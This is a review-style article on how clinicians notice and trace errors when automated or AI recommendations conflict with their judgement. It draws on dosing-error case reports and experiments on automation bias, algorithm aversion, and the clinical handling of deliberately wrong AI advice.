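# How people detect faulty inputs and errors when automated recommendations conflict with expert judgement

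## What can a disagreement between an expert and an automated tool reveal?

A recommendation tool is any automated system that gives an expert a score, diagnosis, warning or proposed action. Hospital software calculates drug doses, cockpit systems warn pilots about nearby aircraft, and some child-welfare agencies use statistical scores when deciding which families to investigate. Most of these tools leave the final decision to a person, partly in the hope that the person will catch the tool's mistakes. When they disagree, the expert may be wrong, the tool may be wrong, or the tool may have worked correctly on bad data, and the expert can't always tell which.

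Bokser (2013), in *A Weighty Mistake*, describes an antibiotic overdose caused by a wrongly recorded weight. Parents brought a 17-month-old girl to an emergency department with an infection around the eye. The triage nurse recorded her weight as 25 kg, but she weighed 25 pounds (11.3 kg). Using software that calculates doses from the recorded weight, the doctors prescribed 225 mg of clindamycin three times a day. The next evening the girl's mother, a medical student, saw the wrong weight on the discharge papers and rang the hospital, where the resident on duty cut the dose to 113 mg. The girl had already taken four doses of about twice the right size, but she had nothing worse than mild diarrhoea and recovered.

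None of the clinicians had caught the error. A doctor who had questioned the 225 mg dose could have suspected a software bug, a bad dosing rule, a wrong weight, or their own memory of the usual dose for toddlers.

### Where the fault can lie

The toddler's weight was a faulty input, meaning data that are wrong, missing, outdated, corrupted or about another case when they reach the tool. Weight errors are common enough to be studied on their own. In *Update on Medication Errors Associated with Incorrect Patient Weights*, Bailey, Gaunt and Grissinger (2016) reviewed 1,291 reports that Pennsylvania healthcare facilities filed over seven years. Of these, 23% involved confusion between pounds and kilograms. Three-quarters of the errors reached the patient, but only 11 were recorded as causing harm.

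A system error is a fault in the tool's software, data links or display that makes the output wrong even if the source data (the readings, records or images behind it) are right. In one of the Pennsylvania reports, a pharmacy had based a patient's dose of heparin, a blood thinner, on a weight of 82 kg when the patient weighed 68 kg. A nurse phoned in the correct weight and a pharmacist updated it. New weights in that hospital's electronic health record did not pass to the pharmacy's system, so a doctor could find the right weight in the record and still be looking at a wrong dose.

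The two kinds can overlap. Another nurse typed 6 kg for a premature infant who weighed 0.58 kg, then noticed the error and corrected it within a minute. The pharmacy still dispensed a potassium chloride dose for a 6 kg baby, apparently because the correction never reached its calculation. The infant's heart slowed, and staff had to resuscitate the infant.

Model error is harder to identify because the tool receives correct data, runs as designed, and still gives a wrong answer. Some likely examples come from Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic in which software interviews patients by chat, reads their records, and proposes a diagnosis and treatment before a physician sees them on video. In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025), experienced physicians graded both the software's proposals and the treating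 physicians' decisions. The software sometimes recommended the emergency department for young, healthy people with COVID-19 who did not need it. In other visits, the software's advice was wrong because the input was faulty, as when a patient's chat answers about shortness of breath differed from what the patient told the physician.

A disagreement can also reveal that the expert is wrong. Physicians at the same clinic prescribed antibiotics for viral infections and overlooked warning signs such as eye pain in people who wear contact lenses. In another Pennsylvania case, a pharmacist accidentally typed a patient's weight into the dose field of a heparin order, changing 12 units per kilogram per hour to 72. The software correctly raised a dose alert, but the pharmacist overrode it. An override is any final decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. The infusion pump also correctly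 raised an alert, but the nurse programmed the pump by hand. The patient received more than 5,000 units in an hour instead of 1,000, though a brain scan showed no sign of bleeding.

These four causes assume that somebody or something has made a mistake, but a disagreement can arise without one. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old with a small clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. The tool recommends a full dose of blood thinner, while the physician would rather withhold treatment and monitor closely. The tool's recommendation is based on the scan and data from similar patients, whereas the physician is seeing a stable patient who is frightened of bleeding again. Clinical guidelines do not settle the matter. Both recommendations may be reasonable on the evidence behind them, or they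 may reflect different weightings of the risk of a clot against the risk of a bleed. Looking for an error in such a case would waste time, but the expert usually can't know at the outset that there isn't one.

### From noticing to reporting

Studies of how people handle bad advice often do not distinguish between four responses. A person can notice the conflict. They can reject the recommendation, with or without knowing why it is wrong. Fault finding means identifying what made the recommendation wrong, such as a particular bad reading. A person can also report the fault or correct it at its source, so that it does not affect later cases.

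People stop at every one of these points. In one of the Pennsylvania reports, a mother told emergency staff that a weight of 21.7 kg did not seem right for her child, but they documented it anyway. Ward staff later weighed the child at 39.8 kg, checked the figure three times and raised the antibiotic doses.

Someone who rejects a recommendation without finding the faulty input behind it may get the same error in the next one. Suppose the toddler's mother had disliked the clindamycin for some other reason and asked for a different antibiotic. Bokser has little doubt that the new prescription would also have been a twofold overdose, because the software would have calculated the dose from the same wrong weight, 25 kg. The pharmacy would probably have received that weight too, so its check would have been unlikely to catch the error.

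A nurse in another of the reports completed all four steps, though not immediately. In the emergency department, she weighed a patient twice on a bathroom-style scale, got 62 kg both times and dosed heparin accordingly. The ward's bed scale showed 72.2 kg. When she heard about the discrepancy, she stood on the emergency department's scale herself and found that it was 10 kg out. The department withdrew the scale until someone had changed the battery, which protected later patients in a way that correcting the one heparin drip would not have.

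Failures in reporting are probably the hardest to notice. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, a protocol for a systematic review, lists some reasons why faults in medical devices go unreported: staff do not connect the event with the device, do not know how to report it, or work in places where nobody reports such events. Reports can also be misleading if nobody has found the fault first. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* gives the example of a blood glucose monitor with 275 reports in the US regulator's database. The database labels 231 of them as malfunctions, but many were due to user error. In one case, the user had inserted expired test strips, so a faulty input was recorded as a device malfunction.

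An experiment that scores only the final decision can show that people rejected bad advice, but not whether they knew what was wrong with it or whether the next person to use the tool would have been safer.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of searching for and weighing the evidence oneself. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, trace the phrase to experiments by Mosier and colleagues with pilots in simulated flight. The bias is associated with two kinds of error. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as the clinicians did when they gave the toddler 225 mg. An omission error is failing to act on a problem because the tool did not flag it, as when a radiologist misses a tumour that the software left unmarked. An omission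 error may involve no visible conflict, since there is no alert or proposal to disagree with.

Alberdi and colleagues think the terms "complacency" and "over-reliance" presume too much about why people make errors when using automated tools. In their work on breast screening, software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays led some readers to make more errors on some cases, and this could happen even when the readers said they mistrusted the software. One explanation they propose is that examining false marks takes time and attention, so readers search the rest of the image less thoroughly. A reader could then miss a cancer without ever having trusted the software, and telling that reader to be more sceptical would not obviously help.

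The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a tool, often after seeing it err, even when it is more accurate. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the phenomenon in *Algorithm Aversion* and ran five experiments on it. In the first, 361 people played admissions officers and forecast how well business students had done. In a practice stage, one group made 15 forecasts and learned the true result after each. A second group saw a model's forecasts for 15 students beside the true results, a third did both, and a control group skipped the stage. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus in the rounds that followed. People who had seen the model perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it. This held even for those who had just seen it beat a human forecaster.

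The participants in those five studies were laboratory volunteers and online workers, not specialists working in their own field, and later research suggests that aversion is less general than its name implies. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, starts from the fact that some studies find a preference for humans and others a preference for AI. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled 440 results from 76,142 participants and found a small average aversion, about a fifth of a standard deviation, that depended strongly on context. Those participants were consumers, not specialists, so one cannot assume that experts lean towards the machine or away from it. A single override doesn't show which way an expert leans either, because a doctor might decline a recommended dose after spotting an incorrect patient weight or simply out of dislike for computers.

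### A thousand cases

A numerical example helps show what a disagreement can reveal. Suppose a tool and an expert each answer yes or no in the same 1,000 cases, without seeing the other's answer. If the tool is right in 90% of cases and the expert in 85%, the tool makes 100 errors and the expert makes 150.

Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the expert is no more likely to be wrong where the tool is wrong than anywhere else. The expert is then also wrong in 15% of the 100 cases the tool gets wrong, so they share 15 errors. That leaves 85 cases where only the tool is wrong and 135 where only the expert is wrong. With only two possible answers, they disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong, which happens in 85 + 135 = 220 cases.

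The tool and the expert could have the same accuracies as before but share 60 errors, perhaps because the same cases are hard for both. In general, if the tool makes T errors, the expert makes E, and they both err on S of the same cases, they disagree in T + E − 2S cases, and those disagreements reveal T − S of the tool's errors.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Independent errors (15 shared) | 60 shared errors |
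|---|---|---|
| They disagree | 220 | 130 |
| – the tool is wrong | 85 | 40 |
| – the expert is wrong | 135 | 90 |
| They agree | 780 | 870 |
| – both are wrong | 15 | 60 |

Even with independent errors, the tool is at fault in only 85 of the 220 disagreements, or 39%, so an expert who treated every conflict as a sign of a broken tool would be mistaken most of the time. Always siding with the tool would leave 100 errors in the 1,000 cases, and always siding with the expert would leave 150. Neither rule makes use of the disagreements, which help only if someone can work out who is right in each case.

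In real disagreements, too, either party can be wrong. At Cedars-Sinai Connect, the software and the physician differed in 199 of 461 visits. In 111 of those, reviewers rated the two recommendations differently and judged at least one inadequate or potentially harmful. They preferred the software's recommendation in 64% of these visits and the physician's in 36%. The exact split is somewhat uncertain, because the reviewers knew which recommendation came from the software and worked for the company that makes it. Still, always trusting the same party, whether software or physician, would have meant following an inadequate or potentially harmful recommendation in a sizeable share of these 111 visits.

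The bottom row of the table is more worrying because the expert shares 60 of the tool's 100 errors. Those 60 pass as agreement, and disagreement exposes only the other 40. If their errors were independent, only 15 would pass. An outside observer might well feel reassured, because the two agree more often when they share errors (87% of the time, up from 78%). If the expert shared all 100 of the tool's errors, they would agree in 95% of cases, and their disagreements would expose none of the tool's errors.

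Sixty shared errors correspond to a correlation of about 0.42 between the two sets of errors, where zero would mean they were independent. Published data give some idea of whether that is realistic. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between human raters and an AI model on a set of AI-safety judgements, and 0.60 between two AI models. The 0.41 is close to the example's figure, but it is weak evidence because the raters and the model were each right only about two-thirds of the time. The Cedars-Sinai ratings imply a lower correlation of roughly 0.18. Software and physician were both rated inadequate or potentially harmful in about 5.4% of visits, compared with the 2.9% expected if their errors were independent. In the 1,000-case example, that correlation would mean about 34 shared errors. Some of the overlap may exist because physicians had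 read the software's advice, which was available to them during the visit, but nobody recorded whether they looked at it.

Accuracy figures alone do not show whether a tool and clinicians get the same cases wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) points out that, of two models with the same 90% accuracy, one may fail on the cases that clinicians get wrong, while the other may get those cases right. The paper therefore recommends that hospitals test a tool on their own cases before adopting it, with clinicians writing down their judgement first. The hospitals would then sort the cases into four groups: those both got right, those only the model got wrong, those only the clinician got wrong, and those both got wrong.

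When a question has more than two possible answers, the expert and the tool can both be wrong and still disagree, for example by choosing different wrong doses. Some shared errors therefore show up as a conflict. When the wrong answers match, the expert may become more confident, which Pozzi and colleagues, borrowing a term from Rosenbacke and colleagues, call false confirmation. The toddler's doctors never disagreed with their software about the 225 mg, and the conflict arose a day later, when her mother read the weight.

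## How often does wrong advice defeat a clinician's own judgement?

To study how clinicians handle bad advice, researchers usually take cases with known answers, make some of a tool's recommendations wrong, and count how many of the errors clinicians accept. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of this kind with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what large language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, or short written cases, and could consult recommendations from the model GPT-4o alongside conventional diagnostic resources. For 22 of the physicians, the model's recommendations were unaltered. For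 the other 22, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The group with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was wider for the participants' leading diagnosis alone, which was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (interval 10.0 to 26.6).

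The average over six vignettes understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the flawed group's recommendations were sound. If the whole loss came from the three vignettes with errors, it averaged about 28 points on those. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the advice. If the others lost nothing, the loss among those who consulted it would be closer to 40 points.

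That arithmetic is rough, and it still doesn't show how often physicians abandoned a correct judgement. They didn't have to record a diagnosis before opening the advice, and the comparison group received good advice rather than no advice. Some physicians in that group may have reached a diagnosis only because GPT-4o suggested it, which would widen the gap between the groups even if bad advice changed nobody's mind. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the trial had no untrained group. The course didn't fully protect these physicians from bad advice, but they may have done better than colleagues who had never taken it.

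### Learning from patients treated by label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians evidence that could have exposed an AI's error. In the first of two online experiments, 105 physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

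The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and to 56% of the others. For an average physician, that was about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the 30 others. At those recovery rates, the physician would have seen about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second. This difference makes the label look right, but it arises only because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug.

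A physician could have avoided this mistake by comparing only treated patients, because 70% of them recovered whichever label they had. Working out how much the drug helped was harder, because it required knowing how many patients recover without it. The average physician left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which was too few to estimate that rate.

At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct answer was 50 for both, because the drug raised the recovery rate by 50 percentage points. The physicians overestimated it for the patients labelled highly sensitive, to whom they had almost always given the drug, with an average rating of 69.5. Their average rating for the other patients, from whom they had often withheld it, was 51.

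In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. A new sample of 118 physicians gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the "low sensitivity" patients, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups. These ratings were almost the same as in the first experiment, where the drug worked. A shortage of untreated patients can't be the whole explanation this time, because an average physician left about 19 of the "low sensitivity" patients untreated and would have seen about 13 of them recover anyway. Vinas and colleagues attribute the result partly to a causal illusion, in which people tend to credit a treatment when they give it often and patients recover often.

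The disease was invented, so neither experiment set the tool against real expertise. The physicians had no patient histories or test results, and nobody told them whether the AI had passed any tests. It was reasonable for them to trust the labels at first, but their trust changed worryingly little after they saw 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, they afterwards rated the classification's reliability at an average of 3.65 out of 5. Vinas and colleagues, who recruited the physicians through a survey platform and took their word that they were doctors, advise caution in applying the results to real clinics. They had earlier found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, so medical training doesn't seem to have offered much protection in this task.

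### Chest X-rays and mammograms

Earlier experiments used real medical images, so specialists could compare the advice with their own reading. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. Two of the eight suggestions were wrong, and the researchers supplied plausible findings to support them. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants believed it came from an AI system and others believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

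The supposed source of the advice made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it, a sign of algorithm aversion, but they were no better at resisting it.

The accuracy of the advice mattered a great deal. Among the radiologists, 28% accepted both wrong diagnoses and 28% rejected both. Among the other physicians, 42% accepted both and 17% rejected both. These shares imply that radiologists accepted about half of the wrong diagnoses and the other physicians about 62%. Gaube and colleagues counted any rejection of a wrong diagnosis as a correct answer, even if the physician replaced it with another wrong one, so a rejection doesn't show that the physician found the right diagnosis.

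Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed an AI was suggesting a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table below adds the group sizes from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) and the average years of experience from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

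| Average experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 years | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 5.4 years | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 15.2 years | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the suggestions were correct. The most experienced readers did clearly better than the others only when the suggestions were wrong, and even they misread more than half of those mammograms. A hospital that tested its radiologists only on cases where the tool was right would not have seen which of them did better when it was wrong.

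The gap between the last two columns may reflect help from correct suggestions as well as harm from wrong ones, because the radiologists could see the suggestions while rating the mammograms. Sánchez also notes that the AI was simulated, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a tool in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the answers. In Sánchez's view, the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice but doesn't show how large the effect would be in routine screening.

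Experience protected people much better in a simulation by Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. Twenty radiology residents each read 15 invented breast cases with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. Residents in their first three years made correct management decisions 77.3% of the time with a sound estimate and 45.3% of the time with a wrong one. For residents in their fourth or fifth year, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

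The task may explain some of the contrast with the mammogram experiment. The residents read descriptions of the imaging findings instead of having to find them in an image, and the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points. The advanced residents evidently noticed the errors, since their median confidence in the estimates was 5 out of 5 when the estimates were sound and 1 out of 5 when they were wrong. For the junior residents, the medians were 4 and 3.

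### Judgements recorded before the advice

Researchers have to record a clinician's judgement before giving wrong advice to see whether the advice changes it. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) tested 181 Swedish primary care doctors and trainees and 78 medical students this way. Participants saw 21 images of children's eardrums for 30 seconds each and classified each eardrum as normal, having fluid behind it or acutely infected. They then classified the same images again in a new order, with probabilities from an invented AI that favoured the wrong diagnosis on three of them.

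On those three images, accuracy fell from 41% to 25%. Participants had given 322 correct answers on their own, and they abandoned 174 of them (54%) after seeing the wrong advice.

Some of those 174 changes may not have been due to the advice, because people also change their answers when they see a difficult image twice. On the other 18 images, where the tool was right, participants still changed 284 (9%) of the 3,132 correct answers that matched its advice. They probably wavered more on the three misleading images, which were harder, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference between 9% and 54%.

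Correct advice changed people's answers about as often as wrong advice did. When participants had first been wrong and the tool was right, they switched to the correct answer in 784 of 1,530 cases, or 51%. Their overall accuracy still rose from 64% to 75%, because the tool was right on 18 of the 21 images. If it had been wrong more often, switching just as often could have made them less accurate than they were alone.

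The 174 reversals can look like a large or small problem, depending on which answers they are compared with. They make up 54% of the correct first answers that were followed by wrong advice, 22% of all answers on the three misleading images, and 3% of all 5,439 answers in the experiment. The last figure is low mainly because the tool was usually right.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Inaccurate advice overturned a correct first assessment at a rate of about 7%, which the paper compares with 6% to 11% in earlier medical research. This rate depends partly on how often the tool was wrong and how often the clinician's first assessment was correct, so it does not mean that clinicians resist bad advice more than nine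 times out of ten.

Rosbach and colleagues could also measure how far the experts shifted their estimates, since participants gave percentages instead of choosing a category. In the final estimates, the AI's figure carried nearly as much weight as the expert's own first estimate. Time pressure did not make reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

In another experiment, radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often whether they saw it before or after judging for themselves. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the study, in which Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram ratings by one category, making them wrong but not obviously so. The six radiologists followed the altered rating in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) when they saw it first, and revised their own reading towards it in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it afterwards.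 The difference of four cases means very little with so few readers.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, found smaller losses when comparing people's decisions before and after AI feedback. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students. When the AI was right, overall accuracy rose by 13.4 points.

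All of these experiments concern advice that people could see. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study by Yan Chen's team that also found omission errors, in which readers miss a problem that the tool has not marked. Ten readers examined 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial tool. With the tool, they caught a median of 39% of the cancers it failed to mark, down from 71% unaided. But they correctly cleared 39% of the healthy mammograms that it marked as suspicious, up from 21%. The tool made these errors itself, although the researchers had chosen a set of cases with many of them. Readers can examine a false mark and dismiss it, but where the tool had missed a cancer, they looked slightly less closely than they had unaided.

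### What planted errors leave untested

The experiments differ in what participants could set against the advice and in how often it was wrong.

| Experiment | Own judgement recorded first? | Evidence against the advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | No | The written case and conventional resources | 3 of 6 recommendations |
| Vinas and colleagues | No | Recoveries with and without the drug | The labels carried no information |
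| Gaube and colleagues | No | The X-ray and a short history | 2 of 8 diagnoses |
| Dratsch and colleagues | No | The mammogram | 12 of 50 ratings, none in the first 10 |
| Hedman and colleagues | Yes | The eardrum image, for 30 seconds | 3 of 21 diagnoses |

Tools in clinical use are probably wrong much less often than the tools in most of these experiments. It is hard to say whether the experiments overstate or understate how often wrong advice prevails in practice. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so clinicians might be more likely to miss a rare error from a tool they trust. But participants know that no patient will suffer, and some may check less carefully than they would at work.

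A larger gap is that these researchers changed the tool's output but not the source data. A radiologist who doubted a planted rating could recheck the unaltered mammogram. The doctors who prescribed for the toddler would have gained nothing by rechecking the record, because it contained the same wrong weight of 25 kg. When the expert and the tool rely on the same faulty input, the expert may have no contrary evidence to notice and could do worse than the participants in these experiments.

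They could also do better. In the heparin case, the health record and the pharmacy's system held different weights. A doctor who compared the two would have found a specific discrepancy, which is easier to act on than a vague sense that a rating looks too high. None of the five experiments in the table included such a discrepancy, so they can't show whether people would find one or how much it would help.

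Participants in these experiments could reject the advice but could not trace an error to its cause. The researchers had deliberately made some of the chest X-ray diagnoses wrong, so there was no mislabelled scan or mistyped age to find. Vinas and colleagues open their paper with the problem of AI systems that rely on incorrect, outdated or incomplete data, but their physicians saw only a label and an outcome and could not check what the label was based on.

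Planted errors also tend to be unrelated to one another, but a single wrong weight can make several of a patient's doses wrong. A doctor might notice that all the doses look high and start to suspect the weight, or might trust the doses because they seem to confirm one another. An experiment that scatters single errors among different patients can't show which happens.

In some kinds of work, the clinician produces the AI tool's input. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators used ultrasound to scan the same five patients with the help of an AI tool. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scanning, since the view, probe pressure and focus can all change the image the model receives. Five patients are too few for a precise estimate. The operators' own biopsy recommendations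 were no more accurate after the AI's advice (69.2%) than before it (69.8%). An operator who doubts the tool has to judge it against their own scan, and a poor view can lead both the operator and the tool to the wrong answer.

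## When clinicians reject a recommendation, do they look for the fault?

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) at Imperial College London watched physicians make decisions in a simulated intensive-care ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, they report that the physicians usually rejected dangerous advice but gave no visible sign of investigating it.

### Six patients with sepsis

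In the experiment, 38 intensive-care physicians each assessed six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A mannequin stood in for the patient, and an experimenter played the nurse, giving scripted answers. The room also had a paper chart, a handover note and a vital-signs monitor. For each patient, the physicians chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and noradrenaline, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure). They also said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion or, if they were senior themselves, a second opinion.

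A screen then showed an AI's recommended doses, and the physician answered the same questions again. Finally, the physician said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The researchers had invented the recommendations, but they told the physicians that the tool had done well on past data and had not yet been tested prospectively. Four of the six recommendations were safe, including the first each physician saw. The other two involved extreme overdosing or underdosing, such as a very large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves and raised blood pressure.

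Physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations (about 63) and 29% of the 152 safe ones (about 44), so roughly four in ten of the recommendations they stopped were safe by the researchers' standard. That standard is debatable, because nobody knows the ideal doses in sepsis and the physicians' own first choices varied widely.

The paper's abstract reports a higher figure: 92% of clinicians rejected unsafe recommendations. This figure includes physicians who did not stop the recommendation but asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior colleague would probably have rejected it. Of the roughly 13 unsafe recommendations that physicians did not stop, they asked for a senior opinion on about seven and did not ask on the other six.

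The abstract compares this 92% with 29% for safe recommendations, but the 29% counts only recommendations that physicians stopped. Physicians also wanted another opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations. Including these would raise the safe figure to between 36% and 65%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. The 83% and 29% are therefore the better pair to compare.

Unsafe advice made physicians more likely to seek help. They wanted another opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation and in 57% after seeing an unsafe one. Junior physicians asked much more often than seniors (70% against 28%), but the two groups stopped unsafe recommendations about equally often. No senior colleague came, so the experiment can't show whether a second physician would have found anything the first had missed.

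In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse then followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind about stopping the recommendation, raising the technology's benefits and limitations and legal questions. Only two of the 38 physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the recommendation to accepting it. It is reassuring that the others held firm, but they could have done so simply because the dose looked dangerous, without knowing what had produced it.

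Physicians who rejected a recommendation were sometimes still influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured this influence by dividing the change in a physician's dose by the gap between the first dose and the advice. A physician who started at 100 ml of fluid an hour, saw advice of 300 and settled on 150 would score 0.25. On this measure, safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly. But vasopressor doses shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice, partly because the unsafe recommendations were much further from the doses physicians had chosen. Physicians who were most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for another opinion.

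*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn, 2023) found a similar mixture when 24 intensive-care clinicians used AI advice on real sepsis cases. Clinicians often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or delayed another. The paper calls this negotiation, and a yes-or-no count of rejections does not capture it.

### Where the physicians looked

The Imperial physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations in unsafe cases and 704 in safe ones, so the physicians evidently noticed something unusual. But they did not look significantly more at the explanations on that screen. Festor and colleagues found no increase in attention to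 the chart or the monitor either, and concluded that there was no outward evidence that the physicians wanted to "debug" the recommendation.

Average fixations on the explanations rose from 75 in safe cases to 94 in unsafe ones, but the study had only 19 physicians, so the difference could have been due to chance. The explanations covered how the recommended dose compared with the alternatives, the predicted effect on mortality, the most influential patient data and the most influential training examples. For a given patient, they were identical whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so studying them more closely could not have revealed the fault.

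The physicians may have had good reason not to go back to the chart, since they had read it a few minutes earlier and had already chosen their own doses. Someone who remembers that a patient's blood pressure is high can reject a large increase in vasopressor without checking the monitor again. Nagendran and colleagues deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme and warn that physicians might respond differently to borderline ones.

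As in the experiments with planted errors, the chart contained no fault to find, and nobody asked the physicians what had gone wrong. The experiment is good evidence that physicians can reject bad advice without looking for a fault, but much weaker evidence that they would fail to look for a corrupted reading if there were one. To test that, researchers could give the tool one wrong reading, leave the true value on the chart, and see which physicians notice the difference.

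### Thinking aloud

Eye-tracking shows where people look but not how they interpret what they see. In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues asked 68 novice and 12 experienced physicians to think aloud while diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The novices were medical students or had up to a year of clinical experience. Each participant diagnosed one patient from a lung scan alone and two with help from an AI, which added a table of lung measurements and a verdict of "COPD" or "no COPD". One of the AI's two verdicts was wrong, though the researchers had told participants that it was 90% accurate. The scan and the measurements always pointed to the right diagnosis, so participants had the information they needed to catch the error.

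In the main experiment, 47 of the novices got 77% of diagnoses right without the AI, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Of the 44 novices who noticed the wrong verdict, 36 had initially formed the right view, but only 24 finished with the right diagnosis, so at least 12 of those 36 must have abandoned a correct judgement.

Jussupow and colleagues distinguish self-monitoring, in which physicians assess their own reasoning, from system-monitoring, in which they assess the tool's. In the recordings, physicians responded in one of six ways when the tool's verdict contradicted their view.

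| Response to a conflict | What the physician examined | When it leads to a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the AI | Nothing further | The physician's first view was wrong |
| Favouring the AI | Nothing further | The AI was wrong |
| Self-justification | The data behind their own first view | The physician's first view was wrong |
| Supporting the AI | Data that might fit the AI's verdict | The AI was wrong |
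| Explaining away | Data that might account for an AI error | The physician's first view was wrong |
| Active consideration | Their own reasoning and the AI's | Seldom |

One novice who favoured the AI had correctly recognised COPD before noticing the tool's verdict of "no COPD". She later recalled wondering, "who's right now, me or the tool?" Without looking at the data again, she weighed the tool's likely accuracy against her own and went with the tool. She said that in a real clinic she would ask an expert.

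Another novice did return to the data, but only to reconcile them with the AI's recommendation. He had noted several signs of COPD, saw that the recommendation conflicted with them, and settled on emphysema, a form of lung damage that can occur with or without COPD. This let him account for the unhealthy appearance of the lungs without contradicting the AI. In practice, the patient might have gone without treatment for COPD.

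Clinicians come closest to looking for a fault when they explain a recommendation away. One physician decided that a single lung-density value had caused the AI's error, and another suspected that the software had displayed the scan incorrectly. But the measurements all supported the correct diagnosis, and the scan had no display error. The advice was wrong because the researchers had chosen a wrong diagnosis for the AI to give. Physicians who explained the advice away were still about as confident as those who had considered both sides, and slightly more satisfied.

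The first of these physicians was right to reject the advice. But if she had reported the lung-density value as the cause, engineers could have spent days investigating a sound measurement. She could also have used the same reasoning to dismiss a correct recommendation. A person's explanation of a fault may be plausible but wrong, so somebody needs to check the proposed cause against the source data.

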